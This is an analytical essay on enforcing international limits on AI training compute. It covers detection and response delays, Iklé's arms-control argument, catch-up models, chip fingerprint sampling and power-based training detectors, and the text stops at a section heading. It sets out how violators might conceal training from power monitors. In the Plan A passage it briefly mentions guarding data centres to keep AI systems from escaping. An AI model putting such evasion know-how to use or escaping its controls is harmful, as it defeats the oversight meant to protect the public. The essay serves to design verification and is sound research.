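# Sanctions after detected violations of AI compute rules: how fast and how credible

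## What happens between an alarm and a penalty

Developers build a large AI model by running a training program on thousands of specialised chips, usually for weeks or months. The program repeatedly adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, until the model does well on its training data. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, put the figure for the most powerful models of 2024 at roughly 10²⁵ FLOP.

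A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which a rule bans a training run, requires approval for it, or requires the developer to report it. Some domestic and European laws already use such thresholds, but no known international agreement does. Any account of how states would enforce such an agreement therefore has to rely on proposals, models, technical tests and the record of arms control.

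Compute can be counted, but the threshold is only a rough proxy for danger. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, call the size of a run only "sometimes a proxy for risk". They would prefer an agreement that permits a model once its developer has made a convincing case for its safety, but they think the science of AI safety is too immature to support such a rule.

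### Why outsiders can monitor compute

A training run's compute is roughly the number of chips, times the operations each chip completes per second, times the seconds they run. A developer with half the chips can reach the same total in twice the time. Inspectors who know where the chips are and what they have been doing can therefore calculate the most compute anyone could have used to train a model.

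Chips are easier to follow than most dangerous goods because so few firms can make them. According to Koopmanschap and Barten's *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), only ASML makes the lithography machines that print the finest circuits, three companies make the fast memory, and TSMC fabricates almost all the advanced processors. Power supply and cooling equipment also reveal large data centres. Scher and Thiergart still prefer tracking chips to searching for buildings, partly because developers are learning to spread one training run across many sites.

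Counting chips is not enough to establish a violation, because the same chips can train a forbidden model or run an ordinary chatbot. Scher and Thiergart describe a system for checking declared compute, meaning the chips and workloads that owners report to the monitoring body. The data centre keeps a register of what its chips did, which doesn't exist for undeclared compute. Inspectors check samples of the register, for example by rerunning some workloads, and the owner then has to show that the unexplained chip-hours are too few for a violation.

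### Four kinds of violation

The most obvious violation, training past the compute limit, may begin late in a run. Suppose the limit is 10²⁵ FLOP and a developer plans a run of twice that size at a steady pace. The developer stays within the limit for the first half of the run, so an inspector who discovers the run in that period has found only an intention to exceed it. If the rule also requires advance approval, an unapproved run is a violation from the first day. Wasil and colleagues count both a run above the threshold and a run without a licence as unauthorised development, and the licence requirement looks more useful for enforcement.

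Failing to report a run is a different offence, because the run itself may be lawful. The omission would often be minor, but inspectors compare everything else they see with the declared record, so a gap in that record weakens the rest of the system.

Owners can also hide chips, though how many they could hide is uncertain. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on the industry, has identified facilities housing about 15% of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. Epoch traced 15.7 million to an owning company, but an inspector who knows who owns a chip may still not know where it is. Somewhere between hundreds of thousands and millions of chips have no known owner. These figures come from public sources and a search limited to large sites, so an inspectorate with legal powers ought to do better. Finding hidden chips would not prove that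 a forbidden run had taken place. Wasil and colleagues suggest that small-scale chip smuggling deserves a milder response than an illegal training run.

An agreement may make refusing inspection a violation in its own right. Inspections depend on the consent of the party under suspicion. If that party can refuse without penalty, it will do so whenever it has something to hide, and no one else will be able to check the alarm. A rule against refusal gives the monitoring body a violation it can establish in a day, because it needs to confirm only that inspectors arrived and were not let in.

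Such a rule also supports deterrence. *Deterrence of Arms Control Treaty Evasion by Suspect Site Inspections*, a 1989 US report, presents a framework in which short-notice inspections deter evasion by raising the probability of detection and reducing the value of evasion to the evader. A free right to refuse would weaken both effects, because an evader who never had to admit inspectors could operate at full scale.

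However, an owner may refuse inspection for innocent reasons. A company may want to protect trade secrets, or a state may run military work in the same building. An agreement would have to spell out what inspectors may see and whether delay or partial access counts as refusal. One way around this problem is to require operators to power off any hardware whose use inspectors cannot verify, a provision Koopmanschap and Barten adopt from a 2025 treaty proposal by Scher and colleagues. An owner who refuses inspection then loses the use of the chips, whatever they were running.

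The response to a refusal may still fail. In 1998 the United States and Britain bombed Iraq because it was obstructing weapons inspectors. In *Securing Compliance With Arms Control Agreements*, a study of four historical cases, Koch, Scheber and Guthe (2018) judge the bombing counterproductive.

### The steps in order

Between the first sign of trouble and a penalty that has some effect lie seven steps.

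| Step | What happens | What can delay or stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm | Monitoring gives a signal that a violation may be taking place, which nobody has yet checked. | The violator can conceal the activity, or false alarms can swamp the analysts. |
| Finding | The responsible body concludes that a violation took place. | The accused can dispute the evidence or deny the access that would settle the matter. |
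| Attribution | Investigators establish which user, company or state is responsible. | Rented chips and shell companies can hide the party behind the run. |
| Decision | Governments or an agency choose a response. | Members can disagree about the evidence, or about who should bear the cost of acting on it. |
| Interim measure | An authority halts or limits the computation while the investigation continues. | The host state can refuse to cooperate, and outsiders may have no technical means of switching the chips off. |
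| Sanction | An authority imposes a cost, such as a fine, the loss of chips or a trade restriction. | The violator can appeal, and the states applying the sanction can lose interest. |
| Effect | The computation stops, or the cost begins to hurt. | The violator can absorb the loss, find other chips, or finish the run first. |

Real cases will depart from this order. An interim measure is most useful early, perhaps straight after the alarm, when nobody yet knows whether the alarm is correct. Attribution may be immediate at a declared data centre, because the owner's name is in the register. Investigators may know who owns the building at a hidden site long before they know what goes on inside.

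Where the steps follow one another, their delays add up. The detection delay is the time from the start of a violation to a finding on which others can act, and the implementation delay is the time from that finding until the response takes effect. The chance of failure also grows with each step. A penalty does not strictly need the interim measure, but it does need the other six steps. If each of those had an independent 90% chance of succeeding, all six would succeed only about 53% of the time (0.9⁶ ≈ 0.53). The chances are probably not independent, since a coalition determined enough to get through one step is more likely to get through the next, but a system that is good at every stage can still let many violators off.

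### Stopping the run and deterring the next one

A response can aim to stop the run, to deter future violations by this violator and anyone watching, or both. A measure that achieves one aim may do nothing for the other, though people tend to speak of "enforcement" as if the two were the same.

If a company finishes a banned run in the spring and pays a large fine two years later, the fine may well deter the next company, but it does nothing about the model, which by then is a file the company can copy and use. If an authority instead cuts the power ten days into the run, the run stops. Without any further penalty, though, the company loses some electricity and ten days of work, and it may think the attempt worth repeating somewhere less visible.

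Which aim matters more depends on the violation. If a developer failed to report a lawful run, there is nothing to stop, and a late fine is adequate. If the run would produce a dangerous model, a late fine helps only to the extent that the developer feared it beforehand. Late fines help least against breakout, one party's secret attempt to gain a decisive advantage before the others respond, because a government that expects to succeed may also expect that nobody will be able to collect the fine.

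### Iklé's question

The idea that detection is not enough is much older than the worry about AI. In January 1961 Fred Iklé, an American strategist who later headed the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, published "After Detection—What?" in *Foreign Affairs*. He was writing about a proposed ban on nuclear tests, at a time when the debate was mostly about how to detect violations. Roberts (2001), in *Revisiting Fred Iklé’s 1961 Question, “After Detection—What?”*, quotes the article at length and compares it with what happened over the next forty years.

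Iklé argued that a government considering cheating is deterred by the consequences it expects after detection. If it believes it can "discourage, circumvent, or absorb our reaction", even a very high chance of detection will not deter it. Those who design an agreement should therefore study how a violator might escape the penalty as carefully as how it might escape detection.

In *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements*, a memorandum for the research institute RAND, Iklé (1960) divided the possible consequences of a violation into four kinds: world opinion, the political reaction of the injured country, military measures that restore the situation as it would have been without the agreement, and measures that go beyond restoration. By Roberts's account, he expected little of world opinion, because "memory is so short". He thought political and economic sanctions could be useful, mainly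 against cautious violators, but doubted that governments would keep them up. The injured country might have other plans for its relations with the violator that could seem more promising than punishing a completed evasion.

Iklé argued that merely restoring the balance after a violation does not deter cheating. If one side secretly tests a weapon and the other responds by testing too, the cheat ends up no worse off than if there had been no treaty, and has a good chance of ending up ahead. Iklé put the cheat's view as "heads you lose, tails we're even". Only punitive measures, which leave the violator worse off than before, would deter it. In his setting, these meant giving up negotiated restraint and rearming, so the injured side had to show that it would accept a heavier defence burden and the risk of a fiercer arms race.

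A little algebra shows how much hangs on the response. Let p be the chance of detection and r the chance that an effective response follows detection. Let G be what the violator gains if no such response comes, and L what it loses, compared with having complied, if one does. The expected value of cheating is then

(1 − pr)G − prL.

A purely restorative response sets L at about zero (the violator still loses whatever it spent on cheating). The expression then stays positive unless detection and response are both certain, so cheating remains worthwhile on average. In an invented example with a 95% chance of detection and a 20% chance of response, the loss has to be more than four times the gain before cheating stops being worthwhile. Perfect detection would only lower that to four times the gain. If detection stays at 95% but the chance of response rises to 90%, a loss of about a sixth of the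 gain is enough.

The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 restricted where the United States and the Soviet Union could build early-warning radars. According to Koch and colleagues, when the treaty was signed, people thought an illegal radar was very unlikely because the other side would almost certainly see it. The Soviet Union built one anyway, near Krasnoyarsk. They write that the likelihood of detection did not deter the Soviet Union because it assumed the American response would be acceptable. One case cannot prove a theory, and Koch and colleagues concede that somebody cheated in all four of the cases they studied. Still, the radar counts heavily against the assumption that visibility alone is enough to deter violations.

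Iklé's argument needs some adjustment to apply to compute. A nuclear test either took place or did not, but Roberts points out that later agreements, above all those on biological weapons, had to separate forbidden from permitted activities in fields where the two look much alike and private firms do some of the work. Limits on training compute resemble those agreements more than a test ban. The restorative response is also a problem here, because if one party breaks a limit and the others respond by resuming their own large runs, they restore the balance by restarting the race the agreement was meant to prevent.

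### Enforcement in the verification literature

Researchers have written a good deal about how to detect violations of an AI agreement, but most of them don't answer Iklé's question. Scher and Thiergart say they cover verification and self-reporting, and they name enforcement among the subjects they set aside. Wasil and colleagues list enforcement as future work and remark that responses should be proportionate to the violation. Koopmanschap and Barten use "enforcement" in their subtitle to mean technical control of the hardware, up to shutting down a whole facility. They assign resolving disputes and penalising violators to an institution, but its design is outside their scope, as are legal and sovereignty problems.

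This division of labour is reasonable, since nobody can punish a violation that hasn't been detected, and the technical questions are hard enough by themselves. But the omission affects the standard that detection has to meet. Wasil and colleagues define "early" warning as warning that comes before a state has gained any meaningful unauthorised advantage. A finding that arrived the day before would meet that definition but be nearly useless, because there would be almost no time to decide on a response and carry it out. The warning has to precede the advantage by at least the time the response takes.

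Governments can save some of that time by planning ahead. Koch and colleagues advise the United States to work out which violations are most likely and how it would respond to each. They admit that a government may not want to be seen preparing for its treaty partner to cheat, but they think the preparation would itself serve as a deterrent.

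## How much time a response has

A government that wants to stop a forbidden training run has to act before the run ends, which can be within days. If it wants to keep a rival from turning the violation into a lasting lead, it may have months or years, since one finished model is rarely enough for that. Simple arithmetic is enough to calculate how long a run lasts, but how long a lead takes to build is much harder to estimate, and published figures range from a few months to more than a decade.

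### How long a run lasts

The sum that gives a run's training compute, turned round, gives its length:

run length = training compute ÷ (number of chips × operations per second per chip × utilisation)

Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that a training program achieves. It is well below 100%, because chips spend part of their time waiting for data. The H100, an AI chip that Nvidia introduced in 2022, performs at most about 10¹⁵ operations per second in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training. At 40% utilisation, it performs about 4×10¹⁴. Ten thousand H100s therefore perform about 4×10¹⁸ operations per second and take 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days, to reach 10²⁵ FLOP. The other run lengths below are calculated the same way.

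| H100 chips | 10²² FLOP | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 18 days | 5 years | 50 years | 500 years |
| 10,000 | 42 minutes | 3 days | 29 days | 9½ months |
| 100,000 | 4 minutes | 7 hours | 3 days | 29 days |

Some proposed thresholds are at the low end of this range. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval and monitoring from 10²² FLOP upwards. By its figures, training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4×10²⁴ FLOP, which would take 10,000 H100s 12 days. It would also ban anyone from keeping more than 16 H100s, or the equivalent in other chips, outside monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. An owner with 16 H100s would need 18 days to reach the approval threshold and five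 years to reach the ban, which is ample time for almost any response.

The weak point of the 16-chip limit is that a violator might link many small clusters, which *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) counts among the obstacles to finding hidden data centres. A hundred clusters of 16 chips would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in 18 days if the links between them caused no delay. They would cause some, but even at a quarter of the speed the run would take ten weeks, compared with five years on a single cluster.

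For a hidden site, the 10,000-chip row is probably the most relevant. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, satellites reliably detect facilities that draw more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones. A site just small enough to escape detection could therefore pass 10²⁴ FLOP in about three days and 10²⁵ in a month. By Scher and Thiergart's figures, 100,000 H100s draw about 130 megawatts, which is much harder to hide. However, they point out that the reactors on some aircraft carriers produce comparable power, so a determined state might generate it in secret.

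Newer chips shorten all these times. Nvidia's B200, a successor to the H100, has a peak of about 4.5×10¹⁵ operations per second in 8-bit arithmetic. Scher and colleagues assume 8-bit arithmetic and 50% utilisation when they estimate training costs. Under those assumptions, 10,000 B200s would reach 10²⁵ FLOP in about 5 days instead of 29. The faster chip accounts for less than half of that speed-up. The rest comes from the less precise arithmetic and the higher utilisation, so a violator could get some of the speed-up on old chips.

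Even for the H100, the estimated length of a run depends heavily on the assumed speed. Epoch AI's *How big could an AI Manhattan Project get* estimates that the equivalent of 27 million H100s would perform about 3×10²⁹ operations in 100 days, which works out at 1.3×10¹⁵ per chip per second, about three times the rate used in the table. A violator with a fixed power supply could also shorten a run by using more efficient chips, if it can still buy them. Scher and Thiergart estimate that performance per watt improves about 1.6 times a year, which would cut a 29-day run to 18 days after one year and 11 after two.

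The formula covers only the training run. Before the run, a developer has to collect data, write the training code and do small-scale tests, and the first attempt at the full run may fail. Investigators who notice these preparations gain time, but most preparations look like ordinary research. An alarm on day 10 of a 29-day run leaves 19 days to confirm the violation, agree on a response and switch off the chips. If the run takes only three days, any response that requires a meeting will probably come too late.

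### What is left after the run

A finished training run produces a file of weights. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. If inspectors arrive the next day and seize every chip in the building, the violator loses the means to train another model but keeps the one it has. An order to delete the weights adds little, because the violator can delete the copy that inspectors know about and keep another, and inspectors can't prove that no other copy exists.

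Physical security can make copying a model harder. *AI 2040*, by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, recommends, rather than predicts, an agreement between the United States and China called Plan A. Nearly all AI chips would go into data centres that both countries can audit. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), a blog post by a contributor to the scenario, the network connections would be so slow that sending out a model's weights would take decades, and guards would search people for USB drives. These measures are meant to keep AI systems from escaping, but they would also hinder an owner who wanted to smuggle out a copy. They would have to be in place before the run ends, and they would not help at a hidden site where the violator employs the guards.

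Destroying weights also has a limited effect because a violator could start again from the best open-weight models, which anyone can download. *AI breakout time*, a forum post from September 2026, argues that destroying the most advanced models would set everyone back no further than these open-weight models, which it places only six to eight months behind the leading closed ones.

A response that comes after the training run can still limit what the violator does with the model. Serving millions of users and running thousands of copies to do research both take many chips. Taking the chips away restricts both uses and delays the next training run. A ban on deployment would hurt a company badly, because it can't sell a model without showing it to customers. It would matter much less to a government that wanted the model for espionage or secret research and could get by with a few thousand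 copies. The case for acting after the run is therefore strongest against commercial violators and weakest when a small number of copies could do the harm.

### Catching up with a paused leader

The economist Li Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models what happens when the violator is a state trying to overtake a rival. Two countries agree to pause their work on more capable AI, and one of them is six months ahead. While both comply, the gap between them stays the same. Then the follower secretly starts again. The leader stays paused until monitoring produces a finding and it has had time to restart, or until the agreed pause runs out. It still has a lead when it restarts if

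min(D + ℓ, R) < T

where D is the detection delay, ℓ the implementation delay and R the time left in the pause. T is the catch-up time, which the follower needs to reach the level at which the leader stopped. To keep its lead after that, the leader has to move at least as fast as the follower's own research.

The leader's only response in this model is to restart, which in Iklé's terms is restoration. The condition therefore shows whether the leader can restore the balance in time, but not whether the follower ends up worse off for having cheated. Gan models deterrence separately, in a game of monitoring and payoffs.

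The follower advances by doing its own research and by picking up knowledge that the leader has already produced, which Gan calls diffusion. Diffusion closes a fixed share of the remaining gap each month, so it is fast while the leader is far ahead and slows as the follower catches up. The follower must close the last part of the gap almost entirely through its own research.

This is why catching up takes longer than the original lead would suggest. If the follower's own research moves at a steady speed a, the gap is G₀ and diffusion closes a share δ of it each month, the catch-up time is

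T = (1/δ) × ln(1 + δG₀/a)

The ratio δG₀/a compares diffusion with the follower's own research at the moment the leader stops. If the follower has been keeping pace six months behind, with diffusion contributing four times as much as its own research, the formula gives a catch-up time of about 12 months, twice the lead. A follower that had kept pace without any diffusion would need only six months, because its progress would not slow as the gap closed.

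Gan's full model also lets the follower's research speed up as its compute grows and its models improve. In that version, diffusion closes 10.6% of the gap each month and supplies 81% of the follower's initial progress. Nobody has measured the 81%; Gan calculated it by working out how much diffusion would reconcile a six-month lead with a 12-month catch-up time, both taken from the AI Futures Project. In the simpler formula, a four-month lead raises diffusion's share to 94%, and an eight-month lead lowers it to 58%.

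### Why the time shrinks

The catch-up time is 12 months if the follower starts cheating on the first day of the pause. It falls to 8.61 months if the follower waits a year, and to 5.74 if it waits two, because the follower has more chips by then and the gap in capability hasn't changed. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months throughout the pause, since companies keep building data centres to serve their customers. In his model, research capacity grows only with the square root of compute, so it doubles every year.

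A detection standard that works at the start of a pause can therefore fail later. Suppose monitoring takes ten months to produce a finding and the leader can restart at once. If the follower cheats from the first day, the leader restarts two months before the follower would catch up. If the follower starts cheating at month 12 of a 24-month pause, it catches up 8.61 months later, between months 20 and 21. The finding arrives at month 22, after the leader has lost its lead.

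Any delay in implementation shortens the response window. If governments need two months to agree on a response and carry it out, the window is 6.61 months for an advance at month 12, and 3.74 months for one at month 24 of a longer pause. Any time a treaty allows for consultation also uses up part of that window. Nuclear safeguards already base the required speed of detection on how quickly a violator could make a weapon, but a compute agreement would have to keep shortening its detection deadline as chips accumulated.

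The leader can also keep its lead because the pause ends, even if it never detects the violation. If the follower waits until month 18 of a 24-month pause to break the rules, it needs 7.1 months to catch up, but the leader restarts on schedule six months later.

Closer rivals leave less time for a response. Gan keeps the six-month lag and varies how much the follower relies on its own research. The catch-up times, in months, are as follows.

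| Follower, six months behind | Cheats at the start | Cheats after 12 months | Cheats after 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 81% of initial progress from diffusion | 12.0 | 8.61 | 5.74 |
| 61% from diffusion | 9.1 | 5.91 | 3.55 |
| 41% from diffusion | 7.6 | 4.61 | 2.60 |
| Keeps pace by its own research alone | 6.0 | 3.26 | 1.71 |
| Same compute as the leader, no diffusion | 4.4 | 2.37 | 1.22 |

A follower with as much compute as the leader can cover six months of the leader's progress in less than six months, because it has more chips now than the leader had at that stage. After a two-year pause, it would need only about five weeks, so even if a violation were found promptly, there would be little time to decide how to respond.

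When two countries are at the same level, a secret advance puts the violator ahead at once, and the catch-up time is zero. Gan then asks how large a lead would decide the contest. If a decisive lead is the equivalent of 12 months of full-speed progress, each side has 12 months to respond at the start of the pause, about seven months one year into it, and less than four months two years into it.

### How far to trust these estimates

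Gan says his inputs "describe a scenario" and are not estimates of what any country can do. One input is that AI takes 18 months to go from automating programming to surpassing the best human experts. This figure comes from the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, which gives it "for the sake of example". Doubling it to 36 months barely changes the result. The catch-up time still falls from 12 months to 5.80 over two years.

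The growth of the follower's compute matters more. In Gan's model, the follower puts its full research effort into the secret programme, whose capacity grows throughout the pause. Under an agreement with working inspections, the programme would have only the chips the follower had hidden. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that no more chips will reach hidden sites if governments track every new one from the factory. Gan's proof that the catch-up time keeps falling requires the follower's research capacity to grow. A fixed stock of hidden chips would remove the main cause of that growth, though secret improvements in algorithms could replace some of it.

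A follower with few chips may still catch up quickly. In Gan's baseline, the follower's own research runs at the speed that 1.7% of the leader's compute would support, yet it catches up in a year. According to Astral Codex Ten, the AI Futures Project gives a much longer estimate for a project with about the same resources. It estimates that China would need "somewhere north of a decade" to reach an intelligence explosion (AI improving itself at a runaway pace) and a decisive advantage if it hid 1.5% of its compute.

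Most of the disagreement probably arises because the two estimates measure different things. Gan's follower has to reach a level that the leader has already reached, and can learn from the leader for most of the way, whereas the hidden project in Plan A has to go far beyond what anyone has built. By Gan's figures, once the follower has overtaken the leader and has nothing left to copy, its research runs at 13% of the leader's full speed at the same level and date. If the leader waits out a 36-month pause while the follower cheats from the start, the follower overtakes it for a time, but the leader still reaches the final level first, at month 39.6.

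A response that misses Gan's deadline may therefore still be worthwhile. The deadline is decisive only if a temporary lead is valuable in itself, for instance because the follower can use its better models for a cyberattack before the leader recovers.

A typical time of more than ten years doesn't rule out trouble sooner. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, a post by one of the plan's co-authors, gives a 20% risk that a hidden project overtakes the agreement or gets on course to do so. This assumes that a competent Chinese project could divert about 0.5% of the world's compute, a colleague's median estimate. The plan's co-authors also disagreed with one another, and *Additional research for Plan A* reports "substantial uncertainty" about hidden projects.

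Scher and colleagues think that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. That is half of Gan's 12 months and matches his case of a follower that relies on its own research. If both countries paused but did not enforce the halt elsewhere, Scher and colleagues expect the next developer to catch up in perhaps a couple of years. These are brief judgements about open competition. A project that had to hide its chips and staff would presumably be slower.

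### Gaining more time

Governments can lengthen the response window by acting faster or by slowing the follower. In Gan's model, halving the rate of diffusion raises the initial catch-up time from 12 months to 14.9. Cutting the speed of the follower's own research by a quarter raises it to 13.5, and halving the growth of its research capacity raises it to 13.3. A few extra months help when the window is less than a year, but none of these measures would make up for a monitoring system that takes a year and a half to reach a finding.

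Openness makes it easier for governments to check each other's research, but it also increases diffusion. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* estimates that hidden projects could use 38% of all progress if developers published their training code and algorithms, compared with 7% under the strictest security. It still favors publication, arguing that regulators would make better decisions and that hidden projects would be small or easy to detect. The case for secrecy would be stronger in an agreement that relied on a quick restart to deter cheating.

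Restarting after a pause carries a risk. In an earlier paper by Gan, *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), a laboratory that resumes has more compute than when it stopped and passes the later milestones faster than it would have without the pause. The faster pace helps a leader recover its position but leaves less time to notice when something goes wrong.

*AI breakout time* proposes designing the whole agreement around the time a violator would need to develop a dangerous model. Its model is the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, which aimed to keep Iran at least a year away from a bomb. For AI, the author wants two to three years between the most capable permitted model and one that could improve itself without human help or enable a biological attack. The wide margin allows for error, since a breakout time that experts put at one year might turn out to be four months. But the author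 believes self-improving AI is only one to two years away at the current pace, so freezing today's models would not provide that margin. Governments would have to restrict chips much more tightly or destroy some of the best existing models.

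## From an alarm to a finding that can support a sanction

A power meter might raise an alarm about a training run within hours. A finding takes longer, because the responsible body has to establish that the run took place, that it broke the rule and that no innocent explanation fits. No single kind of evidence can establish all three. The timings below are rough estimates, since rival states have never operated such a system.

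| Evidence | What it can show | How soon | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power sensors | Chips are working in the rhythm of a training run | Hours to a day | How large the run is, and whether it is training at all |
| Network sensors | Which data passed between chips | Recorded at once, but useful only after a check | Work on chips that have no sensor |
| Chip logs | A particular chip held part of a particular model | At the next inspection, often weeks later | Work on chips with no logs, or with disabled ones |
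| Re-running declared work | The declared work produces the recorded results | Days to months, depending on how often owners report | Work the owner did not declare |
| Inspections | The chips are where the owner says, and nobody has tampered with them | Soon after inspectors get in | What the chips did earlier, if the logs are missing |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Plans, orders and purposes | Unpredictable, but possibly before the run | Whether the witness is right |
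| National intelligence | Potentially any of the above | Unpredictable | Whether other states will believe it |

Governments can speed up most of the technical checks by paying for more of them. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* estimates that getting results several times faster, for instance by having owners report every few days instead of every few months, raises the cost by about the same factor. Saving a few hours has little value if governments then need days to consult.

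### Sampling chips

Several later proposals draw on the sampling argument in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023). The paper proposed that AI chips save a fingerprint of the model weights in their memory at random moments, on average once every ten days. The chips' owner would keep a record of every training run. An inspector who found a fingerprint would ask for the matching record, check that the recorded training would have produced that fingerprint, and learn from the record how large the run was.

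One incriminating chip is enough, so inspectors need to check only a sample. If a share q of the chips carries evidence, the number they must check to have a probability p of finding at least one is

n = ln(1 − p) ÷ ln(1 − q).

Suppose a company owns 100,000 H100s and secretly runs 3,800 of them at full speed for 30 days, which is enough for about 10²⁵ FLOP. About 95% of those 3,800 chips will have saved at least one fingerprint, so the share of all the company's chips that hold evidence of the run, q, is about 3.6%. Checking 63 chips gives a 90% chance of catching the run. Repeating this every 30 days takes roughly 770 checks a year. Using fewer chips over more months hardly helps the company, because inspectors have more chances to pick each chip.

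The number of checks falls as the forbidden run gets larger. For the same owner, Shavit calculated 60 checks a year for a run of about 1.3×10²⁶ FLOP, but 24,300 for one the size of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model. A worldwide system that limited runs to 10²⁵ FLOP and covered 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, would need an estimated 232 inspectors, each checking 1,000 chips a year. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities, had 280 inspectors in 2021.

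That comparison now looks optimistic. At the same assumed speed, the system would need about 470 inspectors for the 20.2 million chips that Epoch AI counts. Lowering the limit to the 10²⁴ FLOP that Scher and colleagues propose would raise the number to about 4,700.

The method is also slow. The 90% figure applies to catching a run within 30 days of its end, and only if the run reaches twice the limit, because fingerprints from before a run passes the limit don't prove a violation. To catch a run in progress, inspectors have to look for smaller runs and sample continuously, which takes many more checks. In its basic form, sampling would supply evidence for a penalty but would rarely catch a run in time to stop it.

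The evidence itself could be strong. Shavit thinks it is plausible, though unproven, that nobody could invent a second training history that leads to the same fingerprint. If an owner withholds the record, inspectors may treat that as a sign of guilt, as they might if a company refused a financial audit. But many existing chips lack the security features for reliable logging, and some do other work, such as climate modelling, that inspectors can't easily tell from training. Some chips would therefore be exempt, and the 90% would apply only to the rest.

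Later designs put the monitoring equipment outside the chip. The working draft *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* describes sensors on the network cables that compute a short code from all the traffic. The code commits the owner to the data without revealing it. Inspectors later pick random stretches of the record, and the owner must feed the original data into a sealed computer, which re-runs the work and outputs only what both sides agreed to disclose. Governments could add this equipment to existing data centres, but would have to wait years for new chips.

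None of this equipment is ready for use against a determined state. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* judges that violators could probably get around both on-chip and off-chip monitoring until research makes substantial progress. Interviews and whistleblower programmes need far less preparation, but their success depends on how many people know about the violation and how loyal those people are.

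### What power use reveals

During a large training run, thousands of chips alternate between calculating and exchanging results about once a second. This makes the data centre's power use rise and fall in a regular rhythm, which answering chatbot users doesn't normally produce. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) presents a detector that follows this rhythm in readings from a meter on the power supply, and tests it on simulated data.

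When the operator hid nothing, the detector caught at least 96% of training runs from five minutes of readings, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. The strongest concealment strategy tested hid training in 73% of five-minute recordings, but evidence builds up as a run continues. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per run, the detector caught 44% of these concealed runs within an hour, 75% within six hours and 87% within a day.

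Watching for more than a day would add little. In nearly all the runs that escaped detection for a day, the evidence was not building up at all, so investigators would need a different kind of evidence to catch them. However, concealment slowed training. In a small experiment, a concealed run needed 93% more compute to reach the same result. At that rate, a 29-day run would take 56 days, giving the slower methods almost four more weeks. The experiment used a model with only 30 million weights, so the extra compute needed for a large model may be quite different.

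The false-alarm rate may also differ in a real data centre. Kimpson and colleagues had no measurements from a whole facility and did not check their own simulation of ordinary chatbot work against real readings. Some lawful work, such as processing a large batch of stored requests, may have a rhythm like training's. Kimpson and colleagues also report that a detector by Rahman and Tajdari, which reads sensors inside the chip, identified training with 98.2% accuracy, but its accuracy fell to between 43% and 87% on the hardest workloads when someone disguised them.

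Even a correct alarm of this kind doesn't show that a training run is too large. If the rules permit small runs, inspectors will find the rhythm of training in many compliant data centres.

Every operation uses energy, but total energy use may not show how much undeclared work a machine has done. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) tested this on Nvidia's A100, the predecessor of the H100, assuming that the verifier had a perfect meter and could check the declared work's number format. It showed that an operator could still hide work equal to 0.41 of the machine's capacity, and calculated that the true limit was no higher than 1.16. (The figure can exceed 1 because chips run faster in some number formats than in others.) An ordinary training run achieves about 0.4 of a chip's peak speed, so in theory an operator could hide a second run.

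The 1.16 figure is pessimistic because it assumes that each hidden operation uses as little energy as the lowest-energy operation Kimpson and colleagues measured, which computed nothing useful. Under much more favourable conditions, the limit falls to 0.059. If that held for 10,000 H100s, hidden work would take about six and a half months to reach 10²⁵ FLOP. But to achieve this lower limit, inspectors would have to re-run the declared work and know the chips' clock speed, and Kimpson and colleagues know of no ready-to-use method for finding the clock speed. If inspectors re-ran the work without knowing the clock speed, the limit would stay at about 1.

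Power readings are therefore better at quickly showing that something like training is happening than at measuring how much compute it uses. Whether the training crossed a compute threshold depends on that amount, so investigators would usually have to check logs or re-run the work to settle the case.

### Why most alarms would be false

Even a test with a false-alarm rate of 0.1% will produce mostly false alarms if violations are rare, as they probably are. If inspectors test 1,000 clusters every day, they will run 365,000 tests a year and get about 365 false alarms. If there are two real violations that year and the test catches 87% of violations, it will produce 1.74 true alarms on average, so fewer than one alarm in 200 will be real.

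The example assumes that inspectors start a new test every day, but the 0.1% false-alarm rate that Kimpson and colleagues report covers one continuous test, however long it lasts. If inspectors never restarted the test, they would expect only about one false alarm from all 1,000 clusters. But a test that has recorded months of innocent work is slow to detect a new violation, so they would have to restart it fairly often.

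A second test helps a great deal if its errors have different causes from those of the first. Suppose each further test catches 90% of the violations that reach it and wrongly flags 1% of compliant cases.

| Evidence required | False cases a year | Real cases a year | Share that are real | Share of violations caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power alarm | 365 | 1.74 | 0.5% | 87% |
| Power alarm and one further test | 3.65 | 1.57 | 30% | 78% |
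| Power alarm and two further tests | 0.04 | 1.41 | 97% | 70% |

An owner accused after two tests is still more likely to be innocent than guilty. With three tests, a false case occurs about once in 27 years, but three in ten violators escape.

The table depends on the tests being independent. A second power meter would add almost nothing as a further test, because the batch of stored requests that set off the first meter would also set off the second. Re-running the declared work is a better test because an unusual power rhythm doesn't affect the result. Innocent causes also tend to persist, so most of the 365 alarms might come from a few clusters. Inspectors could investigate those clusters once and then discount their alarms, but that would make it easier to hide a violation there.

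### How much proof to require

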